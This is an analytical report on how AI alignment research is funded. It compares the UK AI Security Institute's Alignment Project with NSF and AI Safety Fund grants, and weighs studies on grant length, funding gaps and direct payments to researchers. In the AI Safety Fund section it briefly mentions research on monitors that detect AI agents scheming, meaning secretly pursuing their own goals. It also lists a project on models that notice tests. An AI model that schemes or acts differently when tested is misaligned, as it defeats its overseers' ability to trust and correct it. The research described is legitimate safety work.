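The £450,000 average comes from dividing £27 million by 60 projects, and the true average may be lower. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the £27 million "available". By August, AISI stated on the fund's website that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects. If the February wording was more accurate, some of the money may not have gone to these projects. The total may also include computing credits. If it includes the full £5 million that Amazon offered, the average project received about £367,000 in cash.

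Grant sizes varied widely. A German team at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which does basic research in machine learning, received enough to employ five researchers full time for two years, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). That is 120 person-months, or £720,000 at the £6,000 a month assumed in the worked cases. Each of the four Canadian projects received $165,000 for one year. If that is in Canadian dollars and a postdoc costs about C$70,000 a year, as CIFAR's Catalyst grants suggest, each project could pay one postdoc for a little over two years, compared with the German team's ten person-years.

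ELLIS Institute Tübingen names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, as its funder. The German grant is also much longer than AISI's published advice would suggest. It lasts 24 months, while AISI had recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly. Applicants who followed that advice may have asked for much less than they could have won, or may not have applied because they couldn't hire anyone for only six months.

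Two of the three German project leaders were also new to their jobs. Maksym Andriushchenko joined the institute in September 2025, the month applications closed, and Sahar Abdelnabi joined in October. A two-year grant gives new group leaders time to recruit. But both had come to lead groups on safety or alignment, so the grant helped them build new laboratories more than it helped them change subject.

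### Ten projects by country, host and discipline

Announcements by AISI, CIFAR, Stanford and the ELLIS Institute describe ten of the 60 projects in enough detail to classify them. Two of the three Stanford projects appear in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's department of management science and engineering.

The table counts each project once, by the country and type of the leader's host organisation. "Home field" means the leader's discipline, regardless of the project's topic. If a project has two leaders, the table gives the field of the first one named.

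| Project | Host | Country | Type of host | Leader's home field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Canada | Non-profit | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | United States | University | Economics |
| Predictable training methods | Stanford | United States | University | Physics |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Stanford | United States | University | Management science and engineering |
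| Data for honest preferences | Stanford | United States | University | Statistics |
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees | University of Toronto | Canada | University | Computer science |
| Corrective training of deployed models | University of Alberta | Canada | University | Statistics |
| Simulated physics data | University of Toronto | Canada | University | Physics |
| Risks of rare failures | University of Alberta | Canada | University | Statistics |
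| Models that notice tests | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | Research institute | Machine learning |

Five of the ten projects are Canadian, four American and one German. These shares are a poor guide to the whole fund, because the sample depends on which institutions publicised their grants. CIFAR announced all four projects it paid for, but the sample includes no British projects, even though the fund is British-led. The sample also covers only three of the eight countries that the UK government counted among the 60 funded projects. It does show that at least five of the 60 projects (8%) are in Canada and at least four (7%) are in the United States.

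Seven of the ten leaders come from outside computer science and machine learning: three statisticians, two physicists, an economist and a professor of management science. If the table classified projects by method, Zhijing Jin's work in Toronto on game theory would also fall outside computer science. This is a wide range for a technical research fund, although all of these fields are heavily mathematical. AISI also lists cognitive science among the disciplines of the 60 projects, but none of the ten leaders comes from it.

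Bei Jiang's project in Alberta is a good example of what a statistician can contribute. A language model might fail so rarely that ordinary testing never detects it, yet still fail often once millions of people use it. According to Brooks, Jiang will estimate such failure rates with standard statistical tools for rare events, which few people currently use to evaluate language models. She can do this without a new theory of alignment.

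Other projects start from alignment questions. Ben Van Roy of Stanford wants to describe mathematically how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi, a Stanford statistician, leads a project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are the clearest example of grantees from a discipline outside AI alignment. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), their project includes work on how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and on institutions and "rules of the game" for deployed systems. Economists have studied comparable problems with firms and employees for decades. Theirs is the one economics project among ten that were partly chosen for publicity, so the sample doesn't show that economists won 10%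 of the grants. AISI picked it as one of three examples to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so it is probably less typical than the other projects.

### How other programs would have treated these ten

Only the four American projects had hosts that met NSF's 2023 conditions. Two of them are mainly theoretical and would probably have failed NSF's requirement to validate techniques on actual learning-enabled systems. Van Roy takes part in two projects, and NSF did not allow one person to take part in two at the same deadline.

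A limit of one application per university, as in AI Forge, would also have excluded at least four of the ten projects, because Stanford has three and Toronto and Alberta have two each. The sample exaggerates this effect because Stanford's and CIFAR's announcements group projects by institution. Even so, three grants out of 60 is a high share for one university when 466 institutions applied.

LawZero, the only non-profit in the table outside the research institute, is based in Montreal, so it could not have led a project for NSF. Nor was it among the four Canadian projects CIFAR funded, so another member of the coalition must have paid for it. So a Canadian non-profit could win money through the shared application route even if CIFAR's own money went to professors. But LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and sits on the Alignment Project's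 advisory board. AISI did not say in its announcement whether he stayed out of the decision on LawZero's proposal.

### NSF's first cohort

NSF funded eleven Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects in 2023. They were from the program's first year and included both Foundation and Synergy grants, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023). Eleven was slightly more than planned, as NSF had expected to make up to nine awards at each deadline. The figures here cover only this first cohort, and it is unclear how many awards followed the second deadline, in January 2024.

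The cohort's $10.9 million averages about $991,000 per project. At least three of the eleven must have been Synergy projects for the total to be that high, even if every Foundation project received the maximum of $800,000.

The eleven projects involve 15 institutions because six of them are collaborations. The University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each take part in two projects.

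NSF's announcement named only the universities, so the projects are easier to classify by topic than by researcher. Eight mainly concern robots, vehicles, power systems and other autonomous or control systems. Two concern generative AI: a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that models will not stray from their intended behaviour, and a UCLA and Illinois project on safety constraints for systems that generate sequences such as text. The last, at Wisconsin, is on detecting data unlike anything in a model's training set.

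We would expect this pattern given NSF's scope rule. For example, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot doing search and rescue in unpredictable terrain and weather. If the robot slips on a patch of oil, the data from that slip is useful for avoiding another. The project fits NSF's call very well, but few alignment researchers would consider it alignment research.

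Perhaps two of the eleven projects are alignment research in the sense used here, and a few others might produce methods that alignment researchers could use. Open Philanthropy's contribution helped fund many engineers who study safety, but most of them seem to have stayed in their existing specialities.

### The AI Safety Fund's cohort

The AI Safety Fund chose eleven projects from over 100 proposals, a success rate of just under 11%. They received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 each. NSF's projects received about twice as much but had three or four years to spend it instead of one.

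The Frontier Model Forum announced the cohort by organisation, so these projects can only be classified by host. The following comparison counts Apollo Research as a non-profit.

| Type of host | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research institutes | 11 | 4 |
| Independent non-profits | 0 | 5 |
| Companies | 0 | 2 |

The two companies are Faculty AI in London and Nemesys Insights, an American firm that will study attacks on industrial control systems. NSF's rules would have excluded both. But four of the five non-profits are American research organisations that could probably have met NSF's conditions for hosts. The topics, the 15-page proposals and the reviewers' preferences therefore probably explain the absence of independent non-profits from NSF's cohort better than the host rule does. FAR.AI, for instance, won money from the AI Safety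 Fund to measure how far language models' defences lag behind attacks, a topic outside NSF's scope.

Most of the fund's other projects test whether AI helps people carry out biological or cyber attacks, or develop ways to detect such attacks. Morgan State University in Baltimore will compare how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Only three or four of the eleven projects deal with alignment or oversight. One is Apollo Research's work on monitors that use only an AI agent's visible behaviour to detect whether it is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Another, at the University of Toronto, studies how sanctions might regulate groups of language models, an idea borrowed from the study of human societies.

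The AI Safety Fund was open to more kinds of organisations than NSF was, but it didn't necessarily bring more people into alignment research.

### How many winners were new to alignment

The Alignment Project invited applications from people who had never considered AI alignment, so one way to test the fund is to check whether its winners had received alignment money before. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) is the best early record of such funding. It lists 24 recipients of a round in which Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million, an average of about $690,000 each if the list is complete.

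One of them is Surya Ganguli of Stanford, whom Open Philanthropy supported for research on interpretability. He now works with the physicist Eva Silverstein on the Alignment Project's study of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. She and Ganguli will test it at larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards safer solutions.

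Silverstein might count as a newcomer because she isn't on the 2022 list, although the optimiser already existed, so she had moved from theoretical physics into machine learning before she won the grant. Open Philanthropy had also funded her co-applicant's alignment work four years earlier. The grant may have drawn Silverstein further towards alignment.

Bengio had also received earlier support from one of the fund's partners, the Canadian AI Safety Institute. iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* lists him as the leader of one of the institute's first ten projects, which studies the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. That money went to Bengio's project and may not have gone to LawZero.

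Two of the ten described projects have a leader or founder who had previously received money for alignment or AI safety. A third, the German team's, is also led by people who were established in the field, because they already ran AI safety groups.

The other seven teams don't appear in these earlier records, but some of their members already knew a great deal about AI, even if a funder could reasonably call them new to alignment grants. Van Roy is well known for his work on reinforcement learning, a method behind much of today's AI training, and Jin, Kong and Jiang all hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Bergemann and Morris, and perhaps Yonatan Kahn, the physicist in Toronto, came from the fields furthest from AI.

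All the leaders have posts at universities, institutes or a well-funded non-profit, and none appears to be a career changer without a research record. This fits the reading of AISI's rules in which "newcomer" means an established scholar from another subject.

Some winners also have more than one funder. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on a stage of training between a model's pretraining and its final tuning, acknowledges grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It is unclear which grant came first. The second may have added little if the team already had enough money for the work, but if the team needed both grants, each funder can fairly claim some of the credit.

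The same check is less precise for the other two programs. Mallon names three Pennsylvania professors who shared in the NSF grants, and none of them was in the 2022 round. Of the 15 institutions in NSF's cohort, 11 had no recipient on the 2022 list. Open Philanthropy seems to have reached new universities by working through NSF, although few of the projects there were on alignment.

Two of the AI Safety Fund's grantees, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, already specialised in AI safety. The University of Illinois grant may also have gone to someone who had received funding before. The Frontier Model Forum did not name the project's leader, but Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the university, received money in 2022 and has studied the project's topic, cyber attacks by AI agents.

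### Where the winners work

Comparing the winners' countries with those of all alignment researchers would show whether the funds spread the work to new places or followed existing centres. However, estimates of the field's size usually count full-time researchers by topic, in very wide ranges, and rarely by country. The 2022 list is a rough substitute that shows where one large funder found promising academics, but it leaves out AI companies, where much alignment research takes place.

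| Group | United States | Canada | UK | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2022 round (24 recipients) | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (11 projects) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Safety Fund (11 projects) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment Project (10 described projects) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

American institutions received 83% of the places in the 2022 round and 73% in the AI Safety Fund's cohort. That cohort had only eleven projects, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI Safety Fund was open to most of the world, but its winners were similarly concentrated in the United States, and the rest are all in the UK and Canada.

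The Alignment Project funded 60 projects across eight countries, and the 2022 round funded 24 across four. Part of the increase in countries reflects the larger number of projects, which would tend to cover more countries even if the funders had the same preferences.

Applicants came from 42 countries, so at least 34 had applicants but no funded project. Whether this reflects a strong preference for a few countries depends on how many applications each country sent. Suppose every application had a 7.5% chance of success, wherever it came from. If the United States, the UK and Canada sent 750 of the 800 applications and the other 39 countries sent 50 between them, we would expect winners from about seven countries. If those three sent only 600 and the others sent 200, we would expect winners from about 16. Winners from eight countries would be normal in the first case and surprisingly few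 in the second.

A country that sends five applications has only about a one in three chance of winning any grant, even if reviewers treat them like the rest. The absence of a Kenyan winner therefore doesn't show that the fund was biased against Kenya. AISI's open eligibility rule is also not evidence that researchers there had an equal chance, because reviewers judged teams' records as well as their ideas, and it is harder to build a strong record at a university with little money for computing.

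At OpenAI's exchange rate, £27 million is about $36 million, which is three times what Transformer estimated Open Philanthropy spent on such work in the year before the launch. At £72,000 a year per researcher, the cost used in the worked cases, £27 million could pay for 375 person-years of research. Many alignment topics have only a few dozen people working on them full time, so that would be a large addition if most of the work were new.

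It is uncertain how much of the funded work would have happened without the grants. The German team planned to employ five full-time researchers, some of whom might otherwise have worked on AI safety with other funding. Professors usually hold several grants already and keep teaching when they receive another. A good estimate would require knowing how many people each project hired and what they had worked on before.

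### People missing from the records

The Alignment Project's figures leave out potential applicants who never submitted a form, so its 7.5% success rate does not depend on how many of them there were.

A funder could fill some of this gap by asking economics departments or alignment organisations that didn't apply whether they had heard of the call, considered applying, or been put off by a particular rule. The answers would be somewhat biased, since people may blame the rules for a decision they made for other reasons, but they would still distinguish those who never heard of the fund from those who read the terms and decided not to apply.

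AISI knows more about the rejected applicants than outsiders do. It published the number of countries and institutions among the applicants, but not the number of applications from each country or the disciplines of the unsuccessful teams. If one economist won funding, for example, outsiders can't tell whether 40 applied and fared poorly in review, or whether the agenda attracted only three, who fared well. Publishing totals by country and discipline at each stage would distinguish these cases without naming anyone.

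It is also too early to know whether the winners will stay in alignment. AISI announced the grants in February 2026, and many projects lasting a year or more are still running. Even later, lists of grants will be a poor guide to who has left the field. Samuel Bowman, for example, was a professor at New York University when Open Philanthropy funded him in 2022, and he later joined Anthropic to work on AI safety. Anyone following only academic grants would have lost track of him when he became more involved in the field.

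Publications and employment records would be better evidence. For Bergemann and Morris, one could check in 2029 whether they, their co-authors or their former students were still writing about the control of AI systems after the grant had ended. Even then, it would be unclear what they would have done without the grant, because AISI's list of winners has no comparison group.

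## Studies of how grants change what researchers do

AISI's list of winners doesn't include a comparison group, but economists studying other fields of science have found some. Some compared biologists on long grants with similar biologists on short ones. Others compared staff whose laboratories lost their funding for a month with staff whose laboratories didn't. Economists have also surveyed professors about what they would do with different grants. Much of this evidence comes from biomedical research, where a laboratory needs technicians, animals and equipment. Alignment theorists need much less, so the results may not apply to them.

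### Long grants and risky research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research, usually funds one specified project for three to five years, and it rarely renews a grant whose project has failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, appoints scientists instead of funding projects. In the mid-1990s, most of its first appointments lasted five years. Scientists could change direction whenever they liked, the first review was lenient, and anyone who lost an appointment received two more years of funding.

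Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 69 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on ordinary grants. The institute chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. To reduce this problem, Azoulay and his colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the Hughes scientists. For the first three results in the table, they also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

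| Papers published after the appointment | Hughes scientists compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers that did worse than any of the scientist's earlier ones | 35% more |

The increase in poorly cited papers is the most informative result. If the institute had only picked rising stars, we would expect more successful papers but not more failures. An increase in both suggests that the funded researchers took bigger risks. They also moved further from their old subjects than the prize winners did, since the keywords of their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less.

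The two groups published at similar rates for about three years, and the Hughes scientists began to publish more only after four or five. Even a long Alignment Project grant ends after two years, and a funder that measured results then could easily conclude that long-term support makes no difference.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of grant length, because the Hughes scientists also had more money, more freedom and better feedback. They published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. They were also exceptional, and all were tenured or on the tenure track. So the study is good evidence that generous, flexible, long-term support changes what leading scientists do, but weak evidence that adding a year to an alignment grant would do the same.

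Exploring new subjects may also make it harder for researchers to win later grants. NIH reviewers gave the Hughes scientists' applications worse scores than the prize winners'. The reviewers may have disliked exploratory work, or the Hughes scientists may have put less effort into their applications because they didn't badly need the grants. If the first explanation is right, an economist who spends two years on alignment could find it harder to win her next grant from a conventional economics funder.

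In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a survey experiment to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effects of money and freedom. They emailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 American research institutions and analysed 4,175 responses. Each professor read about a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options, such as working faster or pursuing riskier projects.

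On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects, but tenured professors were an exception. Making a grant 2.7 times as long raised the share who chose riskier projects by about ten percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. This is probably because a junior professor who faces a tenure decision in three years has to publish before then, even if her grant lasts six.

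If the same holds in alignment, longer grants would encourage risk-taking mainly among people like Bergemann and Morris, who already have secure jobs. But the result may not apply to non-profits. A researcher at a small charity often has a job only as long as the grant lasts, so a longer grant gives her some of the security that tenure gives a professor. Myers and Tham surveyed only professors, so their results don't show whether longer grants would also encourage non-profit researchers to take risks.

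The survey of professors found small effects overall. Changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30% would shift the share of professors choosing a given strategy by an estimated one or two percentage points. Alignment programs differ by far more than 30%. NSF's longest grants were eight times as long as a six-month grant from AISI, and the shortest grant in the survey was two years.

Only 3.3% of the professors they contacted completed the survey. Respondents and non-respondents had similar funding and publication records, which is somewhat reassuring. A more basic problem is that people may not do what they say they would. Over half of the professors chose riskier projects, perhaps partly because taking risks sounds admirable. Such exaggeration should be about equally common among professors shown short grants and those shown long ones, so it distorts the comparison between the two groups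 less than the totals.

### What an extra year is worth

Myers and Tham also asked professors how much grant money they would give up for more time. An imaginary donor offered either a grant of a stated size lasting two to five years or a second grant lasting six to ten years, and professors named the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. On average, they would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of the money, for one more year. Excluding the 10% of professors most willing to trade money for time lowers the average to about $34,000.

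Myers and Tham got these figures by assuming that the value of a grant of A dollars for D years is proportional to A^0.767 × D^0.233. They estimated the exponents from the answers. With these exponents, a 1% increase in money adds more than three times as much value as a 1% increase in length.

The same formula also makes an extra year more valuable when the grant is short, which weakens the apparent case for short grants. The share of the money a professor would give up for an extra year is 1 − (D ÷ (D + 1))^0.304, found by setting the value of the original grant equal to that of a smaller one lasting a year longer. The table shows this share for grants of different lengths.

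| Length of the original grant | Share of the money a professor would give up for one more year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% |
| 1 year | 19% |
| 2 years | 12% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 5% |

The first two rows are extrapolations, since nobody in the survey considered a grant shorter than two years. They probably understate the value of time to a team that has to hire. If such a team accepted 28% less money to extend a six-month grant of £100,000 to 18 months, it would have £72,000. Under the assumptions of the worked cases, that would pay for about nine person-months of research after recruitment, compared with six from the original grant.

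American professors also have less reason to care about a grant's length because they expect to win other grants. The average respondent already had about $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. Myers and Tham predicted that researchers who raise money easily would care less about length, and the answers fit that prediction. An independent researcher with no other income would presumably give up a larger share of the money in exchange for another year.

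Myers and Tham's main conclusion is that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. In alignment, large six-month grants would tend to attract established groups, and smaller, longer ones would attract people who depend on a single grant, even if both groups would work in much the same way once funded.

### Paying researchers to change topic

NIH has the same difficulty as alignment funders when it wants more research on a neglected disease. Scientists propose their own topics in its ordinary competitions, but it also issues special calls for research on particular diseases, groups of patients or methods, usually worth $2 million to $3 million each. The economist Kyle Myers wrote in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that funders have long assumed scientists will adjust their research to fit such calls.

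Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, tested that assumption on 453 calls from 2006 to 2009. Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply varied with the money available and the topic's similarity to their earlier work. Scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing research, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

The abstract of an early draft of the paper estimates that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which the draft describes as a small change of direction, takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted that abstract in *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract gives no figure and describes the amount only as substantial, so the $1 million is best treated as a rough indication.

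Changing research topics is probably easier for many of the people alignment funders want to attract than it is for biologists. A biologist who starts studying a different disease may need new animals, new equipment and a technician who knows how to use them, while an economist who moves into alignment may need only time and a few collaborators. But some difficulties are much the same in both fields. The economist still has to read an unfamiliar literature, and the colleagues who decide on her promotion may not value papers about language models.

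Organizing an agenda by discipline, as AISI did, may make it easier for researchers to move into alignment. Myers's findings suggest that this attracts people more cheaply than larger grants do. But researchers may apply because they would have to change their work very little, as seems to have happened with NSF's first cohort.

Applicants also have to consider their chance of winning. Multiplying the Alignment Project's success rate by its average grant gives an expected value of only about £34,000 per application. For the AI Safety Fund, the same calculation gives about $50,000. Newcomers probably have below-average odds, and they must learn something about the field before they can write a proposal. Myers and Tham put success rates at major funding agencies at roughly 10% to 20%, so a professor may well have better odds in her own field.

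Special calls still seem to be worth their cost to NIH. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them were more productive, which may more than offset the extra money. An alignment funder might see the same benefit if its calls attract people as accomplished as Bergemann and Morris.

Larger grants may discourage people from trying something new. In the survey by Myers and Tham, raising the hypothetical grant from $100,000 to $1 million increased the share of professors who would expand existing projects by about six percentage points and reduced the share who would start work in new directions by about four. The second result could be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made. They suggest it may be because a new direction needs people who are hard to find, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a small grant is enough to explore an idea but a large one is hard to spend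 until those people arrive. This fits the worked case of the economist who spends most of her £100,000 on her own time.

Small grants can also be attractive because they come with fewer conditions. Science|Business' *How letting researchers have fun pays* describes interviews with researchers who had each received about €266,000 over two years from a scheme that judged ideas instead of CVs. They said they preferred this money to larger grants with more bureaucracy, though as winners they may have liked the format more than most researchers would. Ignoring CVs would also help career changers.

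Newcomers may also want to spend some of the grant on training. Even the established professors in the American survey would have spent about 8% of their hypothetical grants on their own training, and the share rose with the size of the grant. The estimate is crude because the professors could only answer "none", "some" or "a lot" for each kind of spending. AISI did not allow spending on training.

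### When funding stops for a month

NIH's standard grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the lead scientist can apply to renew it. Even successful renewals can arrive late, for example because Congress has not passed a budget or the scientist had to revise the application. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses these delays to study what happens to a laboratory's staff when its money stops. It covers only grants that NIH renewed, so all the laboratories in the study did work that NIH considered worth continuing. About a fifth of the grants had a funding gap of more than 30 days.

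"Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps" uses university payment records linked to tax and employment records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each relied on one NIH R01 grant. A funding gap raised the chance that a person had no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years, and about half of those who were out of work because of a gap seem to have left the country. Staff who continued to work in the United States earned 20% less than those whose laboratories had no gap.

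Funding gaps did the most harm to people early in their careers. Graduate students and postdocs became 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no American job, while professors were no more likely to lose their jobs. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, perhaps because people start looking for other work as soon as the renewal is in doubt. One lead scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had taken another job before the money came.

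The results hold when Tham and colleagues compare grants that needed the same number of attempts. This comparison matters because laboratories with late renewals might be weaker, since a scientist whose first application fails has to revise it and wait. They also studied 1,200 laboratories with several R01s and found that gaps had no effect on staff, presumably because another grant could cover the salaries. If weak laboratories were the real cause, one would expect some effect in this group too.

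Short grants expose alignment researchers to more possible funding gaps. Suppose a group relies on one grant at a time, its funder always renews, and one renewal in five arrives over a month late. Over five years, a group on five-year grants faces one renewal and a 20% chance of a gap. With one-year grants, it faces five renewals and a 67% chance of at least one gap. With six-month grants, it faces ten renewals and an 89% chance. Assuming that the funder always renews is optimistic, because only about 20% of R01 renewal applications succeed in a given year, and the Alignment Project did not open again.

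Alignment staff may have better alternatives than biomedical staff. A machine-learning engineer who leaves a university could join an AI company, probably for more money, and might continue to work on alignment there, in which case the field would not lose her. This is less likely for a philosopher or an economist, who might return to an old subject. It is also less likely in countries without large AI companies, unless the researcher is willing and able to emigrate.

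### Money paid directly to individuals

When the Soviet Union collapsed, public funding for its scientists almost disappeared. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered them $500 each, about a year's salary at the time. To qualify, a scientist needed at least three papers in listed journals since 1988, a low income and no recent long stay abroad. The program had no panel to judge proposals and no host organisation to hold the money. The foundation began paying within four months of announcing it.

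*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used the publication rule as a natural experiment, comparing scientists who had just enough papers to qualify with those who had one too few. It found that the grants more than doubled the number of papers published by scientists near the cutoff and kept more of them in science. The published version (Ganguli, 2017) reports that the effects were long-lasting and that over 28,000 scientists received grants. At $500 each, that comes to about $14 million, well under half the size of the Alignment Project.

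These scientists faced an emergency that has no real counterpart in alignment, and many used the money for food and other basic needs. Ganguli argues that grants usually have much smaller effects in rich countries because scientists there can find money elsewhere. By that reasoning, another grant may change little for a Stanford professor who already has several, but the same amount could determine whether an independent researcher works on alignment at all.

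Regional differences within Russia support this argument, because the grants did most to keep people in science in regions outside Moscow, where wages were lower and other funding was scarcer. Alignment funders might therefore get more additional research from a lecturer in Nairobi or an engineer in São Paulo than from a well-funded laboratory in California, provided the quality of the work is similar. But the engineer may have a well-paid software job, in which case a modest grant would influence them less than a year's salary influenced Russian scientists in 1993.

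The program was also designed to keep existing scientists, and everyone it paid already had at least three papers. A similar publication requirement for alignment grants would exclude most career changers and many people in fields that publish slowly. It would be easy to apply and hard to dispute, but the grants would mostly go to people already doing research.

The Soros program shows that a funder can pay thousands of people directly in difficult conditions. Recipients promised to spend most of their time on research, but Ganguli notes that the foundation could hardly enforce this, so the grant may have been close to a gift. A private donor can accept the risk that recipients won't do the research more easily than a government body such as AISI can.

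National funders would also care whether recipients stay in the country. The $500 grants seem to have discouraged emigration, though only from Moscow. The foundation also gave leading scientists $1,000 to divide among their teams. These team grants seem to have helped the leaders emigrate later, probably by keeping them productive enough to find jobs abroad. That would be a failure for a Canadian program meant to build a national research community, but it may not matter to a funder that only wants more alignment research.

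### The case for short, quick grants

The evidence so far mostly favours longer grants, but alignment research can become outdated faster than biology research. New AI models appear every few months, so a team that plans three years of experiments on today's models may spend the last two studying systems that few people use. Short grants let a funder redirect money as the models change and drop weak projects early. A funder that expects very capable AI within a few years also can't wait four or five years for the benefits seen among the Hughes scientists.

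There is some evidence that shorter grants make people work faster. In the survey by Myers and Tham, halving the length of a grant raised the share of professors who would prioritize speed by about four percentage points.

A better example is Fast Grants, a COVID-19 research program that the economist Tyler Cowen ran in 2020 with Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, it offered academic scientists $10,000 to $500,000 and promised decisions within 48 hours. It raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants (RealKM, 2021). OpenAI's later Superalignment Fast Grants were a separate program.

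The founders later surveyed the recipients and received 81 responses. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. One grant went to a saliva test developed at Yale. The team could not get money quickly from its own school of public health, although Yale has an endowment of over $30 billion.

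The funder questioned its own recipients, who had good reason to be grateful. The program also received about 4,000 serious applications, so thousands of rejected scientists could have served as a comparison group. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 64% would have found the money elsewhere a few weeks later.

Fast Grants also accepted only lead researchers who were already working on COVID-19. It shows what quick money can do for people who know their subject, but alignment funders also want people who are new to alignment. An economist might need six months to learn how developers train language models and which problems are still open, so a six-month grant would end just as she was ready to start her research.

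This reply is weaker than it first appears, because nobody had worked on COVID-19 for long in early 2020. Many of the scientists who qualified must have switched from related subjects within weeks, before they had a grant. A virologist could do this because most of her skills were still useful. Some alignment newcomers, such as the statistician Bei Jiang, are in a similar position, but a software engineer who has never run a research project is not. So short grants exclude some kinds of newcomers much more than others.

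A quick decision is also different from a short grant. OpenAI's Superalignment program offered quick decisions and grants of up to two years, while AISI planned to take about ten weeks to decide on grants that could be as short as four months. The argument from urgency mostly supports quick decisions. It supports short grants only if researchers can't change their plans once they have the money.

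In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 78% said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. A team may adapt faster with a two-year grant that lets it switch to a new model or method than with four six-month grants that each require an application. If each decision takes ten weeks, a team on a six-month grant has to submit its next proposal by week 16 to avoid a gap in funding.

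A physicist given two years of unrestricted money by an alignment funder might go back to physics. The funder could let her change methods and questions as long as she stays within alignment, but it would still have to trust someone with no record in the field. The Hughes institute could be lenient because it chose scientists with outstanding records, and about 15% of them still lost their appointments at the first review.

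A funder's choice depends largely on how much time it thinks is left. If the next two years matter most, it should probably give quick grants to people who already work on alignment and accept that few others will join. If the field will still need many more researchers in ten years, it makes sense to pay economists and statisticians while they learn, even though they may produce little in their first year.

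A funder that is unsure about a newcomer could start with a small grant for her own time, then provide two or three years of support if the work goes well. The funder needs to tell her from the start that this second grant is available, and decide on it before the first one runs out. Otherwise she may return to her old field just as she is becoming useful.
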